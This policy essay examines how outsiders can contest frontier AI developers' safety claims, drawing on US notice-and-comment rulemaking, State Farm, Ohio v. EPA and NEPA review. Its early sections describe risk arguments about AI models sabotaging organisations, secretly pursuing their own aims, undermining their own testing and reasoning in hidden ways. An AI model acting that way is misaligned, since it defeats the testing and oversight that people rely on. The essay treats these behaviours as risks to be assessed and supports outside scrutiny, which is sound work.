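# How outsiders can formally contest AI developers' safety claims

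## What it takes to contest a safety claim, and how influence is measured

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes models up to a year behind the state of the art. The companies that develop frontier models test them for dangerous abilities, such as help with making biological weapons or breaking into computer systems, and publish a judgement of how much risk remains. That judgement and the developer's evidence for it make up a safety claim. A contest procedure is a set of rules that lets an outsider dispute a safety claim and requires someone to deal with the dispute. An outsider is a person or body that neither works for the developer nor decides on the release. AI has few contest procedures, but other fields have had them for decades. US agencies take comments on draft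 rules, courts hear challenges to environmental studies, and panels of outside experts advise on new drugs.

### What developers publish

An objection that waits for a model's release can come after some of the risk has begun. Staff may work with a model long before the public does, or instead of the public. The developer Anthropic was heavily using a "Model 2" internally and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A release can also happen in stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model that the company released in two forms in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for vetted users.

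A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. In the September card, Anthropic determined that Mythos 5.1 does not cross its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Outside experts who tried to plan attacks with the model never rated its help at the level of a world-leading specialist. They also found that it had few new ideas and presented guesses as figures. A second exercise supports the determination less clearly. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, planned a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from the specialists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic interprets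 the results as showing that specialists keep a modest edge. A critic could accept every score and still reject the determination, because it depends on a judgement about what the scores show, and Anthropic makes that judgement "with some uncertainty".

A risk report is a developer's periodic written argument about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers all the company's models, including those it runs only internally, and weighs its safeguards along with the models' abilities. Anthropic publishes these reports under its safety framework, the policy that sets out which risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts and what it then does. The argument about sabotage, in which a model tampers with an organisation's systems or decisions, has four numbered claims:

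1. Experience with earlier models gives little reason to expect dangerous goals.
2. Testing found no such goals.
3. The model could not have undermined the testing.
4. Its capacity for hidden reasoning and for long tasks is limited.

The conclusion is that the risk is "very low but not negligible". Headline risk levels like this are hard to refute because they are expressed in words rather than probabilities. They are also easy to mix up. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of an earlier system card, which had listed the alignment risk (the risk from a model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low", while the body of the card listed it as "very low".

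A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a top claim into smaller claims and ties each to evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Google DeepMind's case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, the subject of *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), has two main steps. The first is that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The second is that tests indicate Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two. Because the steps are stated separately, a critic can challenge the tests or, without disputing them, deny that severe harm requires so much stealth.

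The critic also has an advantage because weakening one component of a safety case can lower confidence in the whole. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small fragment of a case about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. Being 95 percent confident in the whole required about 99.3 percent confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. If a critic lowers confidence in one component to 80 percent, confidence in the whole falls to about 77 percent. This calculation assumes that the components are independent, and a case with several separate lines of support would lose less confidence.

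Safety engineers such as Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases start when the model is already built, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that confirms what the company has already decided.

### Why developers may misjudge their own models

A developer has a financial and reputational stake in whether its system is judged safe. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) identifies two problems this can cause. The developer may misstate what it knows, as tobacco companies did for about fifty years, or it may avoid finding out. Barrett and colleagues add a third problem, which can arise without bad faith. People trying to show that a system is safe reason differently from people trying to learn whether it is,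 and may, for instance, test for hacking ability with tasks that happen not to reveal it.

Outside testers do not remove the problem if the developer controls the terms. Anthropic used external evaluators for its September card but ran most of the tests itself. Brundage and colleagues found that developers across the industry can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information.

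Self-assessment has some value, and developers sometimes report against their own interest. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Axios reported that Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Anthropic's report, which it published on its own schedule, also disclosed that contractors had used its models for eleven months with the bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

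Barrett and colleagues propose that developers argue for safety as strongly as they can while critics look just as hard for flaws, so that the two sides correct each other's bias, as prosecution and defence do in court. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. The comparison with a court is a good one, but a prosecutor sees the evidence, speaks before the verdict and faces a judge who has to rule, while a critic of an AI model may have none of these advantages.

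### Five parts of a contest procedure

Any contest procedure can be taken apart into five questions.

1. When can the critic object? An objection to a draft can change it cheaply. One that arrives after the decision has to undo something. A system card comes out with the model, so a critic who depends on the card is already late.
2. What evidence can the critic see? Published results rarely show the exact conditions of a test or whether the developer softened a bad finding. The evaluation group METR, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, drew on five passages that are missing from the public version of Anthropic's February report.
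3. Who may object? The answer may be anyone at all, only people with an injury of their own, or only those whom the developer invites.
4. Who must answer? Under a duty to respond, the decider has a legal obligation to answer significant objections with reasons. Without one, even a powerful critic may have to keep asking, as a follow-up letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress illustrates.
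5. What can the critic force the decider to do? The range runs from nothing, through explaining or redoing the analysis, to stopping the project.

Strength in one part does not make up for a gap in another. A right to comment that is open to everyone achieves little if the decisive test results are secret. Full access is also of little use if the reviewer must keep quiet and the developer may ignore the findings. The second and third parts are also in tension, because the more sensitive the evidence is, the fewer people a developer or government will let see it.

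### How US courts review a decision

Several of the procedures that can force a decision-maker to act end in a US federal court. The main statute is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Because the Act doesn't cover private companies, an outsider cannot use it to sue a developer over a release, but may be able to sue an agency that has approved, licensed or exempted something.

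The plaintiff first needs standing, the legal right to bring the case. That usually requires a concrete injury to the plaintiff that the agency's action caused and a ruling could remedy. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, explains in *Judicial Review of Agency Action* that the Act lets people "adversely affected or aggrieved" by an agency's action sue, and that judges have worked out over time who qualifies. A small chance of a catastrophe that would affect everyone is a poor basis for standing, because courts look for harm that is imminent and particular to the plaintiff. The agency must also have finished deciding, since the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* lists final agency action among the conditions for a suit under the Act.

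The court then normally looks only at the record, the documents and data on which the agency based its decision. The earlier stages therefore matter more than they seem to, because a critic usually cannot use a study that they found after the decision, or that they had in time but did not submit.

Judges usually apply arbitrary-and-capricious review, asking whether the agency reasoned adequately, not whether it was right. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court called this review "narrow" and told judges not to substitute their judgement for the agency's. The agency must still examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation. In practice, a critic is more likely to succeed by showing that the agency overlooked an important problem than by showing that its experts weighed the evidence badly.

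When a plaintiff wins, the court usually orders a remand, which sends the decision back to the agency for more work. It may also order vacatur, which cancels the decision. Without vacatur, the decision stays in force while the agency repairs its reasoning. In either case, the agency may reach the same result again.

Whether courts may vacate a regulation for everyone is in dispute. In 2022 the federal government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that judges may set a regulation aside only for the parties in the case, a position Chief Justice Roberts called "fairly radical" (Congressional Research Service, *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act*, 2025). The Court expressly left the question open in *Trump v. CASA* (2025). Outsiders have more at stake than companies do. A company challenging a regulation needs only a ruling that the agency cannot apply it to that company,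 but a neighbour challenging somebody else's permit gains nothing from such a ruling, because the permit never applied to the neighbour. Nachmany (2025), in *Vacatur as Complete Relief*, warns that the narrow reading could leave such third parties without a remedy. According to a February 2026 essay on *Notice & Comment*, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, courts may still vacate where nothing less would give the plaintiff complete relief.

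### Measuring influence

A critic has influence when the decision differs from what it would have been without the critic. Nobody observes that alternative decision, so most of the usual measures use a substitute for it.

| Measure | Stand-in for D₀ | Overstates influence when | Understates influence when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes between draft and final text | The draft | The agency had planned the change anyway, or put in points to give away | The agency softened the draft in advance |
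| Agreement between advice and decision | None | Both bodies read the same evidence the same way | The advice wins a warning or a restriction but not a refusal |
| Court reversals | The decision under challenge | The agency reissues it with better reasons | The agency settles, or wins and changes its practice anyway |
| Delay | The planned timetable | The project was late for other reasons | The critic wins a change that takes no extra time |
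| Withdrawn projects | The original proposal | The money ran out | The sponsor never applied because it expected a fight |

Agreement is probably the easiest of these measures to misread. Suppose an advisory panel and a regulator each approve four applications in five, choosing at random and ignoring each other. Both will approve 64 percent of the time and both will refuse 4 percent of the time, so they will agree in 68 percent of cases without any influence. If both are competent and read the same file, they will agree even more often, still without either influencing the other. Disagreements are more informative, especially where the regulator had recorded its own view before the panel met.

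The figures also depend on which cases they include. Agencies tend not to send easy cases to a panel. If an agency makes 100 decisions, refers the 20 hardest and changes its mind on 5 of those, the panel altered a quarter of the decisions it reviewed and a twentieth of all decisions. Both figures are correct, and the panel's supporters and critics will quote different ones. Similarly, the win rate in court says little about decisions in general, because plaintiffs choose which decisions to challenge and an agency with a weak case may settle before a judge rules.

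Anticipation is harder to account for, because it can make a strong procedure look ineffective. A firm that expects a tough hearing may run the extra study or drop the riskiest feature before it applies. Critics then find little to object to, and the count of changed decisions stays near zero, just as it would if everyone ignored the procedure. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need evidence from before the application, such as internal memos, abandoned designs, or a change in what firms propose after the rules change.

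Lost suits can be a misleading measure of influence too. While a case is pending, an agency may write the missing analysis, or a laboratory may add a safeguard to improve its position, so a plaintiff can lose after getting part of what they sued for. A loss can also do harm if the ruling makes it harder for the next critic to get into court.

The most convincing evidence of influence is a dated record of a draft, a specific objection, a changed text, and a statement from whoever made the decision that the objection was the reason. Without that statement, the timing can suggest the wrong cause. Anthropic moved from "very low" to "low" while outsiders were reviewing its risk reports, so someone comparing only the dates might credit the reviewers. Anthropic attributed the change to disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It had begun searching its own test transcripts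 on July 23, according to the letter from Rep. Casar's office, two days after its competitor OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

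## Notice-and-comment rulemaking: how comments bind an agency and who changes rules

Under section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, a US federal agency that wants to issue, change or repeal a rule must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and explain the final rule. Lawyers call this procedure notice-and-comment rulemaking. Anyone may take part, and the agency must respond to their comments.

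### From proposal to lawsuit

The text of section 553, in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, places few requirements on an agency. The agency must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, that cites its legal authority and gives either the proposed rule or a description of the issues. Interested people may then submit written data, views or arguments. The agency must consider these submissions and include in the final rule a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. Most rules cannot take effect until 30 days after publication. The section sets no minimum length for the comment period and gives commenters no right to an oral hearing.

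Courts have added most of the protections for critics. Section 553 does not require an agency to publish the data behind its proposal. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules, created that duty in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), which held that an agency may not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows. In *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), the same court faulted the Federal Communications Commission for blacking out parts of the staff studies it released on radio interference. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court and now on the Supreme Court, wrote separately that the duty had no basis in the Act's text. His objection has force because the Supreme Court held in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) that courts may not impose extra procedures on agencies. Some statutes avoid this problem by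 addressing disclosure directly. The Clean Air Act, for example, bars the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from basing certain rules on data missing from the docket, the public file for the rule.

The duty to respond to comments also goes beyond the statute's text, but the Supreme Court recognised it in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). The D.C. Circuit explained in *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977) that an agency only has to answer comments that raise a point relevant to its decision and would require a change in the proposal if accepted. The agency can reject such a comment if it gives a reason.

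The final rule may differ from the proposal, since comments would otherwise be pointless, but it must be a "logical outgrowth" of it, meaning that commenters could have seen the change coming. In *Chocolate Manufacturers Association v. Block* (1985), the Department of Agriculture had proposed changes to food packages for low-income mothers and children that allowed flavoured milk, then removed the milk after commenters objected to the sugar. A federal appeals court sent the rule back for more comments because chocolate makers had had no warning that they needed to defend flavoured milk. The doctrine protects people who kept quiet because the draft suited them, but it also makes large concessions to critics harder, because the further a comment moves the agency from its draft, the more likely the agency is to need another round of comments.

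The last step is a lawsuit, and the comments largely determine what the parties can argue. Under the Clean Air Act, challengers may raise in court only objections that commenters made with "reasonable specificity" during the comment period. The court judges the agency on the reasons it gave when it issued the rule, so the agency's lawyers cannot supply a missing answer later.

### Petitions for a rule the agency has not proposed

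People can comment only on a proposed rule, and an agency may never propose one. Section 553 therefore gives interested people a right to petition for a new rule, an amendment or a repeal. *Capturing the Regulatory Agenda* (Walters 2019) explains that the agency must give petitioners a reasonable answer in a reasonable time. They can sue if the agency ignores the petition or rejects it arbitrarily. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the EPA had acted arbitrarily when it denied a petition to limit carbon dioxide from cars.

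The result in that case was unusual. Walters traced every petition to three non-environmental agencies from 2000 to early 2016. Businesses petitioned more often than public-interest groups and individuals did, but they mostly won modest changes, such as an update to an outdated requirement or some relief from one. The agencies largely ignored ambitious petitions. Walters found little evidence that business controlled the agencies' agendas or that petitions could force agencies to take on large new problems.

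Petitions can move quickly when the agency already wants to act. In May 2017 a group of electric utilities asked the EPA to revisit its rule on coal ash storage. The agency agreed four months later, and by July 2018 it had relaxed the requirements in a final rule. By contrast, the petitioners in *Massachusetts v. EPA* filed in 1999 and waited eight years for a ruling that the agency's refusal to act was unlawful.

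### The airbag option in *State Farm*

The leading case on how well an agency must explain its decisions concerned the repeal of a rule. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to install crash protection that works without any action by the occupant. Carmakers could choose airbags or automatic seatbelts, which attach to the door and close around the occupant. The department's road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimated that the devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

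NHTSA had assumed that 60 percent of new cars would have airbags. By 1981 it was clear that carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent, and that people could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. The agency decided that it could no longer count on the requirement, which would cost about $1 billion, to improve safety much. After taking written comments and holding hearings, it withdrew the requirement. State Farm, a large car insurer, and an association of other insurers sued.

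All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed to address an obvious alternative. If detachable belts did not work, it could have stopped accepting them and required airbags, which it still considered effective. Justice White wrote for the Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983) that "not one sentence" of the agency's explanation discussed an airbags-only rule. The carmakers' lawyers offered reasons against such a rule, including the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and the risk of a public backlash. The Court refused to consider these reasons because NHTSA had not given them itself.

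The decision does not require an agency to examine every idea a critic can think of. NHTSA could not defend its silence about airbags because they were already one of the two approved ways to meet the standard, and the agency itself had judged them effective and worth their cost. It could much more easily have ignored an untried device, even one that a commenter had described in detail.

The Court remanded the decision to the department rather than ordering airbags. The department then adopted a new standard that required automatic protection in all new cars after a four-year phase-in starting in September 1986, according to a Justice Department brief. The insurers got the requirement back, but the phase-in began about five years later than the 1977 rule had planned, and carmakers could still choose which device to use.

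### One unanswered comment in *Ohio v. EPA*

*State Farm* concerned an option in the agency's own standard. The Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) shows that even a thin objection in the comments can affect a rule.

Ozone pollution drifts across state borders. In 2022 the EPA moved to reject 23 states' plans for limiting the pollution they send to their neighbours and proposed a single federal plan instead. To set the limits, it looked for what it called the "knee in the curve", the point beyond which more spending in the upwind states would do little to improve air downwind. Commenters said the rejections were legally flawed. Two industry groups added that if the EPA ended up treating the state plans differently, it would have to redo its assessment and modelling.

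Courts then began to suspend the rejections. Eventually 12 of the 23 states dropped out, and they accounted for over 70 percent of the emissions the plan was meant to address. The EPA had added a clause to the final rule keeping the plan in force in whichever states remained, but it had not explained whether the same limits would still be cost-effective there.

The Court voted five to four to suspend the plan while the lawsuit continued, but only for the states and companies that had asked for relief. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the EPA had sidestepped the concern and that "awareness is not itself an explanation". The clause hurt the agency's case because it showed that the EPA had understood the objection.

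Justice Barrett's dissent makes a strong case that hardly anyone had raised the objection. She traced it to one sentence, which an industry coalition wrote in its comment and another group repeated almost word for word. In that sentence, the coalition complained that the EPA had proposed the federal plan before it finished rejecting the state ones, but did not mention the knee in the curve or states leaving the plan after it became final. Barrett also argued that the limits came from nationwide data on each industry, so the number of states made no difference. The EPA had said so in detail in spring 2024, when it refused to reconsider the plan on that ground, but the Court could not consider an explanation the agency gave after issuing the rule.

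The justices disagreed about how much of an argument a commenter must spell out. The majority asked only whether the agency had notice of the objection "in substance, if not in form". If judges follow that approach, it will help commenters who wrote vaguely, but agencies will have to guess which passing remarks could lead to a lawsuit. *Ohio v. EPA and the Future of APA Arbitrariness Review*, a post published by the Yale Journal on Regulation, found the dissent more convincing but expected the decision to matter for later cases because it rested on a failure to respond to comments.

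No court decided whether the limits were wrong. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Air Transport Rules* page gives the later history. In September 2024 the D.C. Circuit let the EPA write a fuller response, and in November the agency suspended the plan nationwide. It published its response in December, and a pipeline company challenged that response two months later, after the presidency had changed hands. The EPA announced in March 2025 that it would roll back the plan, the D.C. Circuit put the case on hold in April, and in January 2026 the agency proposed to approve the plans of eight states. The unanswered comment had delayed the limits for less than nine months before the EPA announced the rollback, which resulted from the change of president.

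### Repeals without comments

Critics can comment through this procedure only if the agency uses it. Section 553 exempts rules about foreign and military affairs, agency management, grants, and contracts, as well as interpretive rules and statements of policy. An agency may also skip comments for "good cause" if it finds that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Courts have treated good cause as essentially an emergency procedure.

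In *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, an April 2025 memorandum, President Trump told agencies to use the good-cause exception, where it applied, to repeal regulations that were unlawful on their face without taking comments. He argued that keeping an unlawful regulation is contrary to the public interest, and that comments are unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal. The memorandum lists ten rulings for agencies to check their regulations against, including *Ohio v. EPA*, which faulted an agency for ignoring comments.

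The argument works best when nothing is left to decide, for example when a court has already struck down the whole regulation. It is much weaker when the agency itself finds the regulation unlawful. Guidance from the White House's regulatory office covers rules that are facially unlawful "in the agency's current view", according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *OIRA Urges Agencies to Invoke APA Good-Cause Exception for Unlawful Rules*. Commenters would often dispute that view. The foundation, which usually favours deregulation, calls the good-cause exception an "alluring shortcut" that agencies should take only in the rarest cases.

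Agencies often issued final rules without notice and comment before 2025. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that agencies had published no proposal for about 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules from 2003 to 2010. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, puts the share at about 31 percent for final rules the administration issued between January 20 and July 31, 2025. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites that figure as a sign of how far public participation has shrunk, but it does not by itself show a decline. The Congressional Research Service (2025) also describes use of the good-cause exception as regular, and notes that agencies often take comments after publication instead. The change lies more in what agencies now do without comments, such as withdrawing protections.

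Several of these moves rely on exceptions other than good cause. The Act does not require agencies to take comments on rules about grants and benefits, but the Department of Health and Human Services had a policy of doing so from 1971 until it dropped the policy in March 2025. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the parts of its civil-rights regulations that prohibited grant recipients from using practices with a discriminatory effect. It took no comments before or after, saying that the rule concerned grants. Hart-Curran and Kranz had found no lawsuit against that rule by June 15, 2026.

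Opponents who sued have had some success. In February 2026 the Justice Department changed how the Board of Immigration Appeals handles appeals, so that many people facing deportation would lose theirs automatically. A federal district court found that this was more than a change of internal procedure and vacated the parts of the rule that had required a comment period. The government appealed in May. The administration has also tried to undo rules through the courts, which likewise avoids a comment period. The D.C. Circuit rejected one such attempt, against the EPA's 2024 soot limits (E&E News, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*).

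A repeal can achieve much of its purpose even if a court later strikes it down. Many of these actions take legal effect immediately, and a later ruling does not undo the extra year a company has already had to comply.

### Whose comments change rules

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared the proposals, final texts and almost 1,700 comments for over 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to move their final rules towards what business commenters wanted, but the researchers found no similar movement towards other commenters.

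In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro looked at 12 prominent rules from seven agencies. Each rule had an economic impact of at least $100 million. He split the comments into 708 separate issues and recorded whether the agency agreed with the commenter on each.

| What the comment asked for or argued from | Agency agreed |
|---|---|
| Clarification | 54% |
| Less stringent regulation | 41% |
| More stringent regulation | 35% |
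| Economic grounds | 29% |
| Legal grounds | 14% |

Overall, requests for substantive changes succeeded 38 percent of the time, which is too often for the comment period to be just a formality. However, this figure counts every issue equally, whether it concerns a reporting deadline or the central limit in the rule. Shapiro points out that agencies may choose to concede issues that leave the core of a rule intact. They may also "over-propose" to leave room for concessions.

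Shapiro's results show a much smaller advantage for those who want weaker rules than the Yackees' work suggests. The two studies could both be right, because Shapiro chose high-profile rules, which politicians and the press watch closely. Most rules get less scrutiny, and a company with a lawyer assigned to the subject may be one of the few commenters.

Money also affects how well people can comment. Daniel Carpenter and his co-authors studied over 260,000 comments on rules that seven agencies wrote under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that followed the financial crisis. According to The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*, wealthier organisations commented more often, and agencies copied more of their wording into the final rules. Comments from companies worth more than $10 billion contained around 1,000 technical terms, compared with about 100 in those from smaller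 companies. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more words of that comment appearing in the final rule.

Carpenter et al. conclude that money buys expertise, which in turn appears to lead agencies to change rules. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests funding lawyers and technical experts for groups that cannot afford them. But shared wording is an imperfect measure of influence. An agency may borrow a bank's definition of a term while rejecting what the bank wanted, or accept a critic's main point but put it in different words.

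Large numbers of comments seem to have little effect on an agency's decision. Advocacy groups and companies often organise campaigns in which thousands of people send similar letters, and the political scientist Steven Balla and colleagues collected about 1,000 such campaigns from the EPA alone. In Shapiro's data, agencies wrote longer responses to issues that several commenters raised, but were no more likely to agree with those commenters. This fits the law, which requires an agency to answer an argument once, however many people make it.

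All of these comparisons begin with the published proposal. By then the agency may have been talking to industry for years, and the comparisons would miss the influence of a company that had already shaped the draft. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) followed a complete set of EPA rules on toxic air pollution from their early development until after they were final. It argues that interest groups take part unequally at these less visible stages, and that the imbalance affects what the rules contain. The Act does not require equal access or a full record of meetings before a proposal, and the agency often needs information that only factory owners have.

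### Do comments inform the agency or prepare a lawsuit?

One view is that comments improve a rule by telling the agency things it doesn't know. Another is that the agency has largely made up its mind by the time it publishes a proposal, and commenters are writing for a judge who may later review the rule.

Shapiro's data support the second view, at least for legal comments, which drew the longest responses and the least agreement. An agency that explains a rejection at length is probably preparing to defend it in court. Requests for clarification fit the first view better, since agencies granted more than half of them. The Dodd-Frank results fit both views, because a comment full of legal citations may inform the agency about the law but also shows that the sender can afford to sue.

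Interim final rules offer a rough test of whether agencies want comments mainly for the information. An agency puts such a rule into effect at once, without a proposal, and takes comments afterwards. It can then publish a final version that responds to them. A 2020 count by the American Action Forum, a policy institute, found that agencies had never finalised about 60 percent of the interim rules published since the early 1990s (cited in Hart-Curran and Kranz). If agencies mainly wanted the information, they would presumably return to the comments more often, but they have less reason to do so once a rule is in force. The test is not conclusive, because some of those rules may have attracted no comments worth answering.

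The evidence suggests that the threat of a lawsuit makes agencies take comments seriously, while good information can persuade them to change the text. If so, the duty to respond is most useful to people who could plausibly sue. Others can still benefit indirectly. In *Ohio v. EPA*, the challengers relied on a sentence that an industry coalition had written. A scientist or small charity without standing could likewise put an objection on the record for someone else to use.

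### The technical objections that succeed

The seatbelt half of *State Farm* shows how differently courts treat different kinds of technical criticism. NHTSA had data on cars that already had automatic belts. Among Volkswagen Rabbit owners, 34 percent of those with manual belts used them, compared with 84 percent of those with automatic belts. The agency gave these figures little weight because the cars with automatic belts would not start unless the belt was fastened, and because their buyers were not typical drivers. The insurers argued that the data showed the requirement would work. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency on how much weight the data deserved, and Justice White called this exactly the type of issue on which judges should be most hesitant to intrude.

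A criticism based on something the agency had overlooked was more successful. People have to remember to fasten a manual belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it. NHTSA's own surveys had found that many people went without belts because of forgetfulness or inconvenience, yet its explanation did not address this difference. Five justices thought this omission made the decision arbitrary, while the other four thought the agency's explanation was sufficient.

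The criticisms that won all nine votes concerned options that NHTSA had already approved. These included airbags and an automatic belt that could not be detached but had enough slack for people to climb out. NHTSA had accepted this belt design in 1978 as safe in an emergency. When it repealed the standard, it grouped the design with the unpopular devices that stopped a car from starting, instead of assessing it separately.

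A technical objection is therefore strongest when it identifies something the agency's conclusion depends on but the agency has not examined. In *Ohio v. EPA* this was the assumption that all the states would take part. The law firm Sidley's *U.S. Supreme Court Stays EPA Ozone Interstate Transport Rule* likewise recommends challenging an agency's factual assumptions during the comment period. The commenter should show where the assumption enters the analysis and how the result would change without it, preferably using the agency's own documents as evidence.

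## Environmental impact statements: what a challenger can force and what courts refuse

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed on January 1, 1970, provides the main US procedure for contesting government decisions about a single project, such as a railway, a dam or a pipeline across federal land. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action, and the alternatives to it, before they go ahead. It does not require them to choose the least harmful option, or even a safe one. An agency may describe a serious harm accurately, decide that the benefits outweigh it, and approve the project.

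### From federal action to lawsuit

NEPA applies when the federal government builds, funds or approves something. It does not cover a wind farm on private land if the project needs no federal money or permit. The action does not have to be a construction project, and opponents have also used NEPA against field tests of engineered bacteria, a pathogen laboratory and a particle collider.

The agency first decides how much study the action needs. If the action is of a kind that normally has no significant environmental effect, the agency applies a categorical exclusion, which takes little more than paperwork. If it expects no significant effects, or is unsure, it writes a short environmental assessment, which leads either to a "finding of no significant impact" or to a full environmental impact statement. About 99 percent of reviews stop at one of the two shorter levels, according to *Environmental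 Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that advises agencies on NEPA.

Critics often challenge the level of review an agency chose, because a short review gives them less material to use. Bennon and Wilson report in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2023) that, historically, NEPA lawsuits have most often been about whether a project's effects were significant enough to need a full statement. Some agencies have tried to avoid a full statement by dividing a large project into parts that each look minor.

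Until 2025, a full statement normally went through these steps:

1. The agency publishes a notice of intent and asks the public which effects and alternatives it should study.
2. It publishes a draft statement and takes comments.
3. It publishes a final statement that responds to the comments.
4. At least 30 days later, it issues a record of decision announcing what it has chosen.
5. Opponents can sue.

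The statement must cover the project's effects, its unavoidable harms, the alternatives to it, and any resources it would permanently use up. The alternatives are especially useful to critics because the agency must put in writing what else it could have done.

The 1970 Act did not mention lawsuits, so challengers sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. This means they need standing, and the court normally looks only at the agency's record. They have six years to file in most cases, but the Breakthrough Institute's *The Procedural Hangover* found that projects typically faced their first challenge less than six months after final approval. If the challengers win, the court usually sends the statement back to the agency, and it may also issue an injunction stopping the project in the meantime.

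### Four rulings that changed the critic's leverage

In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), environmental groups challenged the commission's rules for applying NEPA to nuclear plants. The D.C. Circuit threw out the rules. It held that judges would check closely whether agencies had followed NEPA's procedures but would leave the final choice to the agency. The court wrote that Congress had not intended the Act to be a "paper tiger". The decision let critics delay a project by finding a gap in its environmental study. By March 1973, opponents had filed 363 suits under NEPA and judges had issued 51 injunctions, according to figures that Bennon and Wilson cite. One early injunction stopped work on the Gillham Dam in Arkansas because the Army Corps of Engineers had not adequately assessed the alternatives.

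The Supreme Court limited this leverage in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), which also barred courts from imposing extra procedures on agencies. Opponents of a nuclear plant in Michigan had argued that the statement should have considered energy conservation as an alternative to the plant. The Court held that an agency need not study every alternative someone can think of, and that critics must explain an objection well enough for the agency to see why it matters.

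*Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) concerned a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. A federal appeals court had ruled that the Forest Service needed a complete plan for limiting the resort's environmental damage and a worst-case analysis. The Supreme Court rejected both requirements. An agency must discuss ways to reduce harm but need not adopt any of them, and it may decide that "other values outweigh the environmental costs".

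The ruling on worst cases affects anyone who objects to a project over the risk of an unlikely disaster. In 1986, the Council on Environmental Quality had replaced its worst-case requirement with a regulation telling agencies to cover catastrophic effects of low probability if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. Critics could cite that regulation until 2025, when the Council withdrew all its NEPA regulations.

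The Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) reduced the critic's leverage much further. Seven counties in Utah wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and wrote a statement of over 3,600 pages. The Board noted that the railway could lead to more drilling in Utah and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but did not fully analyse those effects. The D.C. Circuit ruled that it should have, and cancelled both the statement and the approval.

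All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, told courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on almost every choice that goes into a statement:

- how long and how detailed it is
- which effects are significant and which alternatives are feasible
- how far to trace a project's indirect effects
- whether to study other projects that are separate in time or place.

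Judges should leave these choices alone as long as they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". The Court also held that an agency does not have to study the effects of a separate project, even if it can foresee that its approval will lead to that project. This is especially so when another agency regulates the separate project, as with the oil wells and refineries.

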